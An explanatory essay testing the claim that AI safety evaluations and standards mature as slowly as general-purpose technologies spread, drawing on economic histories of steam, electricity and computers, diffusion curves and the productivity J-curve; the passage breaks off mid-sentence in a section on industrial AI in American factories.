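# Why general-purpose technologies take decades to integrate, and whether AI safety evaluations and standards can keep pace

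## What is a general-purpose technology, and what has it to do with safety standards?

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). These technologies change how people work and travel, but they also create new dangers, so someone has to work out how to test them for safety and what rules to set. That work is at an early stage for AI, although doctors, lawyers and teachers already use AI systems.

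*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, April 2024) describes how a group at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini models. Its conclusion argues from history that technologies such as generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) typically take many years, sometimes decades, to mature, find suitable uses, spread and become deeply integrated. It says that safety evaluations and standards also take many years, and evolve "in tandem with technology use cases". A use case is a particular purpose, setting and group of users for which someone deploys a system, such as summarising discharge notes in a hospital or helping a teenager with homework.

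Most people would nod at this. But several of its terms need pinning down before anyone can check it.

### The definition

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology in the 1990s and defined it by three properties. The technology is pervasive, meaning that a wide range of sectors use it. It keeps improving long after it is first used. It also makes invention more worthwhile in those sectors, and their inventions increase demand for better versions of the technology.

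Electricity is a good example of a general-purpose technology. It lit homes and drove machines in almost every industry. Generators and grids kept improving for decades after Edison opened his first central station in 1882. Electricity also led to inventions by people outside the electricity business, such as the electric arc furnace for making steel and the factory floor laid out around many small motors. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, rank electricity and information technology as perhaps the two most important so far. The catalytic converter is in nearly every car but isn't a general-purpose technology, because it does a single job and no other industry has reorganized around it.

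Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, ran an early test of whether AI is a general-purpose technology. They sorted about 134,000 computing papers and asked whether deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, was growing fast, spreading into new fields and having an impact there. They found all three, but only in research papers, which doesn't show that the same was happening in workplaces such as farms and hospitals. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI became a general-purpose technology with large pre-trained models. Before them, a model that predicted pneumonia learned from one hospital's cases and might fail at another hospital, whereas a pre-trained model can do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for.

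*AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI satisfies all three conditions. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) is more cautious, saying that generative AI looks like a new general-purpose technology that is still early in its spread. The caution seems right because the further inventions come slowly, so calling a young technology general-purpose is partly a forecast of what other people will do with it.

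Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues wrote about "paradigm-shifting" technologies. They did not use the economists' term "general-purpose technology", which is the nearest well-defined category.

### From invention to everyday use

How long a new technology takes depends on where you start and stop counting. Grübler's *Time for a Change*, an essay on how technologies spread, uses nuclear power to separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention came when Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed that controlled fission was possible. Innovation, or product development, came sixteen years later, in 1958, when a plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to generate commercial power. Diffusion followed, and some forty years later more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20% of American electricity. For several hundred major innovations of the past two centuries, the gap between invention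 and first product was typically fifteen to forty years.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same scheme to AI in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and also distinguish adoption from diffusion. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it can require changes to firms, norms and laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as an example of a product, and individuals who build simple apps with AI as an example of early adopters. Integration comes last, when people have rearranged work, buildings, skills and institutions around the technology.

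Adoption figures can also mislead because they often don't distinguish between breadth and depth of use. Breadth is the share of people, firms or countries that use a technology at all, and depth is how much each adopter uses it, in hours, tasks or output. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures are more than two years old, but they show how much the two measures can differ.

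The difference matters a lot for safety, because a chatbot can endanger many people before any hospital has reorganised around it. If it gives dangerous medical advice once in ten thousand conversations, and a hundred million people each ask it one question, it will give about ten thousand dangerous answers.

### Measuring the speed of diffusion

A graph of use over time usually looks like a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling-off. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve:

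$$Y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_m)}}$$

Here $Y(t)$ is the level of use in year $t$, and $K$ is the ceiling that use approaches. The midpoint $t_m$ is the year in which use reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest, and $b$ sets the steepness. Since few people can picture a value of $b$, Grübler converts it into $\Delta t$, the number of years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Use stands at 10% when the exponential term equals 9, and at 90% when it equals 1/9. Those dates fall $\ln 9 / b$ years before and after the midpoint, so

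$$\Delta t = \frac{2 \ln 9}{b} = \frac{\ln 81}{b} \approx \frac{4.39}{b}$$

By this measure, the American canal network took 31 years to grow and surfaced roads took 64, while cars replaced horses in 12. In two large samples of technological and social change in the United States, Grübler found an average of 40 to 60 years, though the largest group of cases took 15 to 30.

The climb from 1% to 50% of a technology's eventual use takes about as long as the climb from 10% to 90%, and it is the part of the curve that should matter most to people who write safety tests. If they start work when a technology is at 1% and need ten years, they will finish early on the canals' curve, with use at about 4%, but rather late on the curve for cars and horses, with use at about 28%.

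Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, compiled 120 historical growth curves and found them systematically lopsided, unlike the symmetric logistic curve. Estimates from early data also tend to put the ceiling too low, and this bias can persist even when 30% of the curve has been observed. An early curve for AI is therefore a poor guide to how many years remain, and that number also depends on whether the vertical axis shows breadth or depth.

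### Evaluation, standard and law

A safety evaluation is an empirical test of whether a system behaves safely or causes harm. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues describe one kind in which testers show a model a picture of a person and ask what level of education the person has. The picture usually doesn't show this, so a confident answer may reveal a stereotype. The test doesn't determine what result is good enough, or what should happen to a model that does badly.

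A standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, test or manage something. The European Union (2024) defines it in its regulation on standardisation as a technical specification from a recognised standardisation body, for repeated or continuous application, "with which compliance is not compulsory". *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* explains that world trade rules also treat standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory, but that the lack of a sufficiently clear definition causes uncertainty.

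A law binds everyone within its scope, and it can require evaluations or give standards legal weight. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, to evaluate them under standardised protocols. Europe also has harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests in support of particular laws. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching law, so a voluntary standard can work much like a rule. But a legal duty to use standardised protocols has little effect until somebody has written good ones.

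Writing good tests requires calibration, which means adjusting a test until its results predict the harm that occurs in real use. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, give the example of a model that writes computer code. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scores, may show that the code works. Monitoring after release may then show that users often misunderstand the code and apply it wrongly. Testers can then add a test of how legible the code is. The need for that test would have been hard to see without watching people use the product.

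### Two premises and an inference

The DeepMind claim can now take a more exact form:

1. Technologies of this kind take many years, sometimes decades, to mature, spread and become integrated.
2. Safety evaluations and standards take many years to develop and calibrate, and they change along with the uses of the technology.

So if generative AI is a general-purpose technology, its evaluations and standards will also take many years to mature, alongside its uses.

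In the original, only the word "similarly" connects the premises. It could mean that writing tests is slow just as integration is, or that writing tests depends on integration, because testers cannot finish a test until they know what people will do with the system. The code example supports the second reading, which is also the more interesting claim. Missing standards may also be one reason integration is slow. Klinger and colleagues observe that when a general-purpose technology changes quickly, potential adopters and the suppliers of skills, infrastructure and standards may all prefer to wait and see.

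Neither version of the claim specifies the time gap between use and standards. Both could take forty years to develop and influence each other throughout, with standards always fifteen years behind, so people can accept the same claim and draw opposite conclusions from it.

Slow integration may give the people who write safety tests more time. The best support for this view comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's transformative effects to take decades and diffusion to be slowest in high-consequence tasks, where safety concerns and regulators already hold it back. They also think that risks arise mainly from deployment and much less from the development of new methods. If they are right on both counts, the most serious exposure should grow slowly enough for people to learn from early failures. Someone who expects a model to cause serious harm before it is widely deployed, or expects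 such harm from the first few people who misuse it, has no reason to accept that conclusion.

The warning is that if testers learn what to measure by watching a technology in use, wide use will come before good tests. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues describe generative AI in roughly this position, because its products are widely used and they judge the evaluation system insufficient. Their account of car safety shows how long this can last. Cars had finished replacing horses on American roads by the 1930s, according to Grübler, but Congress didn't pass the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act until 1966, after deaths had mounted and campaigners had pressed for it. The DeepMind group acknowledged the difficulty and cited the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people understand a technology's harms best when it has become hard to change.

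Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure use differently. The reassuring reading depends on depth and integration, which have historically been slow, while the warning reading depends only on breadth, since shallow use by very many people can do plenty of damage. Both could be correct about the same technology in the same year, so evidence that integration takes decades would support the premise of the reassuring reading without showing that standards will arrive in time.

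Even the first premise needs that evidence, because Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues cite no source for either historical pattern. A few lines later they recommend that AI developers learn from safety research in healthcare, aviation and the car industry. They cite work from those fields but don't say when people adopted each technology or when anyone had a working safety test.

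## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to change the economy?

In the United States, electricity took about forty years to go from first commercial use to a clear rise in national productivity, and computers took about forty-five. Steam took about eighty years in Britain counting from James Watt's improved engine, or nearly 140 counting from the first engine. So the DeepMind group's first premise is broadly right about the past. Electricity's delay is usually explained by owners having to rebuild their factories before electricity became profitable, but recent research has cast some doubt on that explanation.

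| Technology | First commercial use | Widespread use | Clear effect in productivity figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1712; Watt's patent in 1769 | 1830, level with water power | After 1830, with a peak in 1850–70 |
| Electricity (US factories) | 1882–83 | 1919, half of factory power | 1919–29 |
| Computers (US) | 1951 | Late 1980s | 1996–2001 |

### Steam

Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine near Dudley Castle in 1712 to pump water out of a mine, and James Watt patented a much better engine in 1769. Neither engine spread quickly. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800 and 120,000 of water power. Steam caught up with water only in 1830. By 1870 steam supplied about nine-tenths of the total, but almost half of that steam power was used in mining and cotton, and farms used hardly any.

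The main obstacle was cost. A Watt engine burned less than half as much coal as a Newcomen engine for the same power, but it worked at low pressure, and for many purposes water power was still cheaper. Cornish tin mines adopted more efficient high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there. Textile mills had to wait for a better boiler, which came in the 1840s. In a mill near Manchester, one horsepower of steam power cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

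Crafts measured what all this did for the economy by growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. For steam engines in factories and mines, the sum has two parts:

$$c = s\,g + m$$

Here $c$ is steam's contribution to the yearly growth of British output per worker. The term $s\,g$ is the part that came from giving workers more steam power, where $g$ is the yearly growth of steam horsepower per worker and $s$ is the share of national income that went to the owners of the engines. The term $m$ is the part that came from cheaper steam, and equals the yearly saving in the cost of power as a share of national output.

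Between 1870 and 1910, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and the engines' income share was 2.2%, which gives 0.09 percentage points. The real cost of a horsepower fell by £3.90 a year. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by the end of the period, so the saving came to nearly £38 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that adds 0.05 points, for a total of 0.14. Crafts made a similar estimate for railways, which ran on steam. The results, in percentage points of growth per year, are:

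| Period | Engines in factories and mines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during the decades usually called the industrial revolution. In a working paper, Crafts put the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), places the peak in steam's contribution about a hundred years after Watt. The two figures correspond to the start and end of the same two decades. Most of that peak came from railways, and the contribution of factory and mine engines was still rising after 1870, so the length of the delay depends partly on which steam engines one counts. The estimates also leave out gains that steam made possible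 in other industries. Crafts thinks those gains also came mostly after 1850, so including them would probably reinforce the late date.

### Factories before and after the electric motor

The first central stations, which generated electricity and sold it to customers nearby, opened around 1881–82. Electricity probably first powered factory machinery in 1883. Yet *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) shows that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899. They supplied 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

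When electricity arrived, a typical factory had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines. Other belts ran through holes in the ceiling to drive the floors above. Because every machine took its power from a shaft, the machines had to stand in rows parallel to it, regardless of the order of the work.

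This arrangement wasted a lot of power because all the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. Turning them could take between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Workers also had to tighten belts and fill thousands of drip oilers. If the engine broke down, the factory stopped. Fire could spread from floor to floor through the holes for the belts.

At first, owners put an electric motor where the engine had been. In 1895 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, visited a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, that took its electricity from a dam upriver. The motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts, and the factory floor was the same as before.

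In the 1890s some firms began to use group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors in about 40 shops. A shop could now shut down its machines without stopping the others, and architects could add wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward with belts. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product.

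The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved steadily through the plant without doubling back. Removing the shafts also made room overhead for cranes and skylights. The Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. Crocker, summarising manufacturers' reports in 1901, said that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they probably describe the better results.

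Unit drive didn't become the usual system until the 1920s, although engineers had been recommending it since before 1900. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign machines they had built for belts. Many factories also had to wait for a utility to supply cheap electricity, and few owners would scrap equipment that still worked. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

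### The surge of the 1920s

The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright linked this history to national statistics in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). They measured growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. In that decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

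Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, not just in a few booming ones such as cars, which makes electricity a plausible explanation for the surge. Factories also began to get more output from each dollar of buildings and equipment, after decades of getting less, and this improvement was larger in industries that had electrified more. Both findings fit the account of unit drive, which let firms put up lighter, single-storey buildings and move materials through them faster.

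Electricity's share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points in the following decade. But output per hour of work, on the figures Devine reproduces, rose by only 12% in the first decade and by 72% in the second. Motors may have done little to raise productivity until firms rearranged their factories around them. Something else may also have raised it in the 1920s.

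David and Wright think electrification and changes in the labour market reinforced each other. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the day* (2023), doubts that electricity deserves so much credit for the growth in productivity. He suggests that America's willingness to let new firms and methods displace old ones may explain it better, because the growth was spread widely across sectors.

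### Computers and the Solow paradox

Manufacturers began delivering commercial computers in 1951. By the 1980s computers were on office desks across the United States, but productivity growth had nearly stopped. Total factor productivity in the American economy grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989 (David, 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). In a July 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists soon began calling this puzzle the Solow paradox.

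They had three main answers: the statistics might have missed much of what computers did, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the economy might have been in the middle of a long transition. David preferred the third and argued for it in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. On this view, computers disappointed people in the 1980s for the same reason that electricity might have disappointed an observer of factories in 1900. Computers and office machines supplied at most 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and about 14% by 1990. David and Wright judged that computers had spread about as far by the late 1980s as electricity had spread in factories at the start of the century.

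Then growth picked up. Crafts, drawing on estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, gives these figures for American businesses outside farming, in percentage points per year:

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| Part due to computing and telecommunications | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| Part due to everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

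On this accounting, computing and telecommunications explain all of the acceleration. The first column covers the years in which Solow was writing. Computing already accounted for half of all productivity growth then, and its yearly contribution was larger than steam's had ever been. It was hard to see because growth from other sources was so weak. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) also found that computing's contribution was relatively large before 1995, and he saw the real puzzle as why economists expected so much so soon.

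The rise of the later 1990s doesn't prove that firms had reorganised around computers, though. About 0.8 of the 1.79 points came from progress in making the equipment, and the rest from firms buying much more of it. If reorganisation had made ordinary firms more efficient, the gain should have appeared mainly in total factor productivity in the rest of the economy, but growth there slowed slightly, from 0.61 to 0.47 points. Many things affect that figure, so it doesn't rule out gains from reorganisation. Still, computers followed the pattern of electricity less closely than the dates suggest. David and Wright themselves warned that a statistical resemblance between the two might be a coincidence and was no basis for a forecast.

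### Did electricity pay sooner where it was cheap?

National figures are consistent with two explanations of the delay. Electricity may have helped factories only after they reorganised around it, or it may have helped immediately, but only the few who could get it cheaply. Researchers need to compare different places or factories in the same years to tell these explanations apart.

That is what Martin Fiszbein, Jeanne Lafortune, Ethan Lewis and José Tessada did in *Powering Up Productivity* (2020), with census data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. They used the fact that early hydroelectric plants sold cheap power but couldn't send it far. Flour milling used a lot of power, and other industries used little. If electricity raised productivity, the gap in growth between power-hungry industries and the rest should have been wider in counties near a hydroelectric plant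 than in counties far from one. Their equation expresses this comparison:

$$\Delta \log y_{ict} = \gamma_t\,(H_i \times P_c) + \theta_{it} + \theta_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ict}$$

The left-hand side is the growth since 1890 in output per worker, net of materials, for industry $i$ in county $c$ by year $t$. $H_i$ is the horsepower the industry used per unit of output in 1890, before electricity reached most factories. $P_c$ equals 1 if a hydroelectric plant was within 70 km and 0 otherwise. The two $\theta$ terms remove whatever affected an industry in every county or every industry in one county, and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. That leaves $\gamma_t$, the extra growth of power-intensive industries near cheap electricity.

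The extra growth appeared early near hydroelectric plants. By 1900, an industry there at the 75th percentile of power use had gained 4% over one at the 25th percentile. The advantage reached about 11% by 1920 and lasted until 1940. When the researchers compared industries without regard to location, as earlier work had mostly done, the gains didn't show up until 1930. They conclude that factories could adapt quickly, and that the main barrier was that electricity was too expensive or unavailable for most potential users.

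The result for 1920 is better supported than the one for 1900. The researchers located hydroelectric plants from a 1912 map, and some of those plants may not have existed in 1900. When they used only counties that already had a large plant in 1900, the estimates became much noisier, although a gain still appeared by 1920. They had data on each industry's electricity use by county only for 1920, so for other years they measured the effect of being near cheap power, not of using it. The study also measures differences between places, which can't be added up into a national total.

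Fiszbein and colleagues also found that factories changed how they worked, but faster than the older account implies. Industries that used a lot of power and were near hydroelectric plants soon had more capital per worker, fewer craftsmen and a wider range of occupations. David and Wright had said that electrification gained real momentum only when electricity prices fell after 1914–17. So the disagreement is over which obstacle held most factories back, and David and Wright put more weight on old factories that were still too useful to replace.

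Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used yearly reports from North Carolina's labour department to follow 714 of the state's cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83% over those years. Because well-run mills might have been the first to electrify, Damron compared each mild's performance before and after it electrified, and set the change against what happened in other mills over the same years. Output per worker rose by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%. This method can't separate the effect of electricity from that of a better manager who arrived at the same time.

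Evidence from the mills gives some support to both explanations. Fully electric mills were about 10% more productive than mills without electricity, while those that combined it with steam or water had no clear advantage, as one would expect if the old shafts and engines got in the way. But this compares different mills, and the partly electric ones were much larger. Supply also mattered. In other industries, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity. Of the 136 cotton mills that opened after 1919, 19 did not use electricity. Five of these were in towns where no other mill had it, and three others had moved into old factories.

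Total factor productivity in American manufacturing rose by 76% in the 1920s. Even if every factory in the country had electrified during that decade and gained the 9% that Damron estimated for cotton, electrification would account for only a small part of the rise. Cotton may be a poor guide to other industries, though, because Damron found larger gains in output per worker there, albeit in patchier records. Earlier growth-accounting studies, including David's, attributed between a quarter and a half of the surge to electrification, which still leaves at least half to other causes.

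### Was the surge only American?

If electrification reliably raises productivity, other countries should also have had a surge. David and Wright thought Britain had a smaller one, with total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rising from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937. Ristuccia and Solomou tested the idea more systematically in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, looking for lasting shifts in productivity as electricity use per factory worker rose in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found a strong relationship in the United States, but it did not hold reliably in the other countries.

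They then examined 108 British industries, using census returns for 1930 and 1935. If electricity was behind the growth in output per worker, the industries that used more of it should have done better. The relationship was moderate at best and weak on many measures. Five years during a depression could hide an effect, since output per worker also depended on how many orders a factory had. A benefit that took twenty years to arrive would also be easy to miss. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that electrification always brings a productivity surge.

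Part of the disagreement about Britain comes from the difference between how widely manufacturers used electricity and how much they used. David and Wright said that electric power had spread as far in British manufacturing as in American by the end of the 1930s. Ristuccia and Solomou found that an American factory worker used about three times as much electricity as a European one for most of the period. Both can be right if British firms had electrified widely but used less power per worker. British manufacturers also paid about 50% more per unit of electricity in 1935, which fits the American finding that the gains depended on price.

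### Three successes

In the United States, electricity had no large visible effect on national productivity until about forty years after the first central stations. None of the newer studies contradicts this, but they leave the cause of the delay in dispute, which matters for any forecast about AI. If factories were slow because they had to reorganise, a new technology will probably meet the same obstacle however cheap it is. If they were waiting for cheap power, a technology that is cheap for its users from the start could spread its benefits much sooner. The local results also show that change can come within ten years in some places even when the national delay is long.

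Three cases are a very small sample, and economists picked them after the fact. Ristuccia and Solomou cite economic historian Alexander Field's survey of eleven published lists of general-purpose technologies, in which only steam, electricity and computing appeared on every list. They doubt that even steam belongs on these lists, because it spread too gradually to cause a sudden change in growth. A technology that started slowly and never had a large effect would not be listed at all. The three cases therefore show that large effects can follow a slow start, but we can't estimate from them how often that happens.

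## Why does integration take so long?

A general-purpose technology is of little use until workplaces, skills, supply networks and laws change to suit it. Different people control each of these, and they often wait for one another. David estimates that these changes typically take "decades, rather than years". Some delays shrink as the technology gets cheaper or better, while others depend on how fast people learn and institutions adapt. People also have to discover what the technology is good for, and that delay matters most to anyone writing safety tests.

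### Spending on everything else

Complementary investment is the spending on training, reorganisation, software or infrastructure that a technology needs in order to yield much. It can cost far more than the technology itself. In 2002 Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang found that each dollar of computer equipment in a company was associated with as much as $12 of stock-market value. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute most of the extra value to what firms build around their computers, such as trained staff and new procedures. The $12 estimate is rough, with a standard error of about $4, and the association may arise because well-run companies buy more computers.

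Firms can move faster if they don't each have to work out the changes alone. A supplier that has already reorganised ten warehouses can sell a tested plan to the owner of the next one.

### Waiting for the other side

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who defined general-purpose technologies, also built a model of why makers and users hold each other up. The maker chooses the quality of the technology, $z$. Each industry that uses it chooses how much to invest in its own inventions, $T$, so as to get the largest net gain:

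$$\max_T \; \Pi(z,T) - C(T), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \Pi}{\partial z\,\partial T} > 0$$

$\Pi$ is the industry's gain before it pays for those inventions, and $C$ is what they cost. The condition on the right means that a better technology makes the industry's own inventions more worthwhile. Users who invest more in such inventions will also buy more of the technology, which gives its maker more reason to improve it.

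A simplified example with invented numbers shows how investment can stall. An AI company could build a reliable medical system for £6 million, and a group of hospitals could rebuild its records to work with it for another £6 million. Together the two projects would create £20 million of value, split equally between the two sides, but neither project is worth anything alone. If both sides go ahead, each gains £4 million. If only one does, it loses £6 million. Each side therefore does best by investing only if the other does, so both may wait indefinitely.

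Even when both sides invest, they will tend to invest too little. Suppose a further improvement would cost the AI company £8 million and create £12 million of value. If the company would get only half of that value, £6 million, it won't make the improvement, although the two sides together would gain £4 million. The problem is worse with many user industries. Each industry that invests makes the technology more worth improving, which benefits all the others, but it isn't paid for that benefit.

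A large buyer that commits early can break the deadlock, as the American military and space programmes did for integrated circuits. Long contracts and published development plans also help. But Bresnahan and Yin point out in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* that coordinating on one technical direction leaves less choice later, and that the chosen technology can itself become a bottleneck, especially if a single firm controls it.

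### Old equipment

An owner who has already paid for a machine compares its running cost alone with the full cost of a new one. Suppose an old machine costs £100 a year to run, and a better one costs £60 to run plus £50 a year in loan repayments. The owner keeps the old machine, because £100 is less than £110. A new firm has to buy a machine either way. If both types cost the same to buy, the old type would cost it £150 a year and the better one £110, so it chooses the better one. Each is choosing its cheaper option, so the industry changes only as old machines wear out or new firms open.

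A lower price for the new machine shortens this delay. Once repayments on it fall below £40 a year, even the owner of a working old machine should replace it. Fast-growing demand also shortens the delay because it leads firms to build new plants.

### Learning by use

Some knowledge comes only with practice. A mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail but be unable to explain how they can tell. Such tacit knowledge spreads slowly because people mostly pick it up by working alongside someone who has it.

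New technology also creates unplanned work. David describes how personal computers changed the production of business letters. Companies now needed style sheets, equipment maintenance, file servers and rules for backing up copies, and a letter could cost more to produce than before. Few companies noticed, because few measured the cost of such tasks. Better-designed software would have removed some of this work, but people still had to use the machines for a while to discover the problems. Firms can learn faster by sharing their mistakes, but doing so may also help their competitors.

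### Shared networks, skills and laws

No single factory can build a power grid or found an engineering profession. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) shows that armed forces also depended on their country's wider industry. Russia's military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it couldn't take full advantage of electricity because the country's electrical industry was weak. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

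With enough money, a network can be built fairly quickly. Skills take longer to develop, partly because teachers need an established body of knowledge to teach. Ding and Dafoe note that electrical engineering and computer science developed as disciplines after the technologies they served. Standard courses then allowed people of ordinary ability to do work that had once required pioneers.

Laws can delay integration even when lawmakers mean to help. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let local authorities buy out private electricity companies after 21 years, which discouraged investors from building systems that would take longer than that to pay off. Parliament did not extend the period to 42 years until 1888. Professional rules can matter just as much, since a hospital has to know who is responsible for a machine's advice before doctors can rely on it. Governments can shorten this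 delay with temporary permits and limited trials, but they still have to see some results before they can write lasting rules.

### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment also distorts the statistics that economists use to judge whether a technology is working. When staff spend a month designing new procedures, statisticians count their labour as an input but count no output, although the firm has made something it will use for years. Measured productivity falls. Later the procedures help the firm sell more, but statisticians don't count them among its inputs, so measured productivity rises too far. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. Their simplest equation for it is:

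$$g_{\text{measured}} - g_{\text{true}} = \frac{rK}{Y}\,g_K - \frac{zI}{Y}\,g_I$$

Each $g$ is a yearly growth rate, and those on the left are for total factor productivity. $K$ is the stock of unmeasured assets, such as procedures and training, and $r$ is what each unit yields per year. $I$ is the number of units the firm adds in a year, $z$ is now the cost of each unit, and $Y$ is measured output. Early on, investment in these assets grows quickly and the second term is larger, so official figures understate productivity growth. Once investment levels off, the first term is larger and the official figures overstate productivity growth.

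A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom can make one unit of goods a year. A worker who spends a year developing new methods makes no goods but creates one unit of methods, worth one unit of goods. From the next year on, each unit of methods adds 0.2 units of goods a year.

| Year | Workers on new methods | Stock of methods | Goods sold | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
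| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 82 | 82 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 108 | 108 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 40 | 108 | 108 | 100 |

In year 3, 80 workers make 80 units of goods, and the 10 existing units of methods add 2. The firm also creates 20 new units of methods, so its true output is 102. Its true inputs are also 102 (100 workers plus 2 units of service from the existing methods), so true productivity hasn't changed, but measured productivity falls by 8.9%. The equation gives the same answer because the yield from methods rose by 2 and spending on them rose by 10, and $(2-10)/90$ is $-8.9\%$.

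An accountant looking at this firm in year 3 would probably call the project a failure. Even at the end of year 6, the firm has sold 16 fewer units in total than it would have without the project, and it doesn't break even until the end of year 8.

In a revised version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that true total factor productivity in the United States was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap came from unmeasured assets linked to software and, to a lesser extent, computer hardware. Research and development had almost no effect on the gap, because firms had been investing in it steadily for decades. The estimates rely on stock prices to value the unmeasured assets, since nobody measures them directly.

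The J-curve doesn't explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Measured annual growth fell by about 1.2 percentage points, while the gap between true and official productivity levels widened by only about 0.3 points a year. Official figures had also been understating growth before the slowdown.

### Evidence from American factories

The dip in the worked example exists only in the statistics, but real firms may also become less efficient for a while. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for such losses with the US Census Bureau. They used a compulsory survey of about 28,500 factories in 2021, and records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms for 2012 and 2017, with growth figures up to 2021. The AI they studied predated chatbots and was mostly built for prediction and control, with uses such as spotting defects on camera and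 forecasting machine breakdowns.

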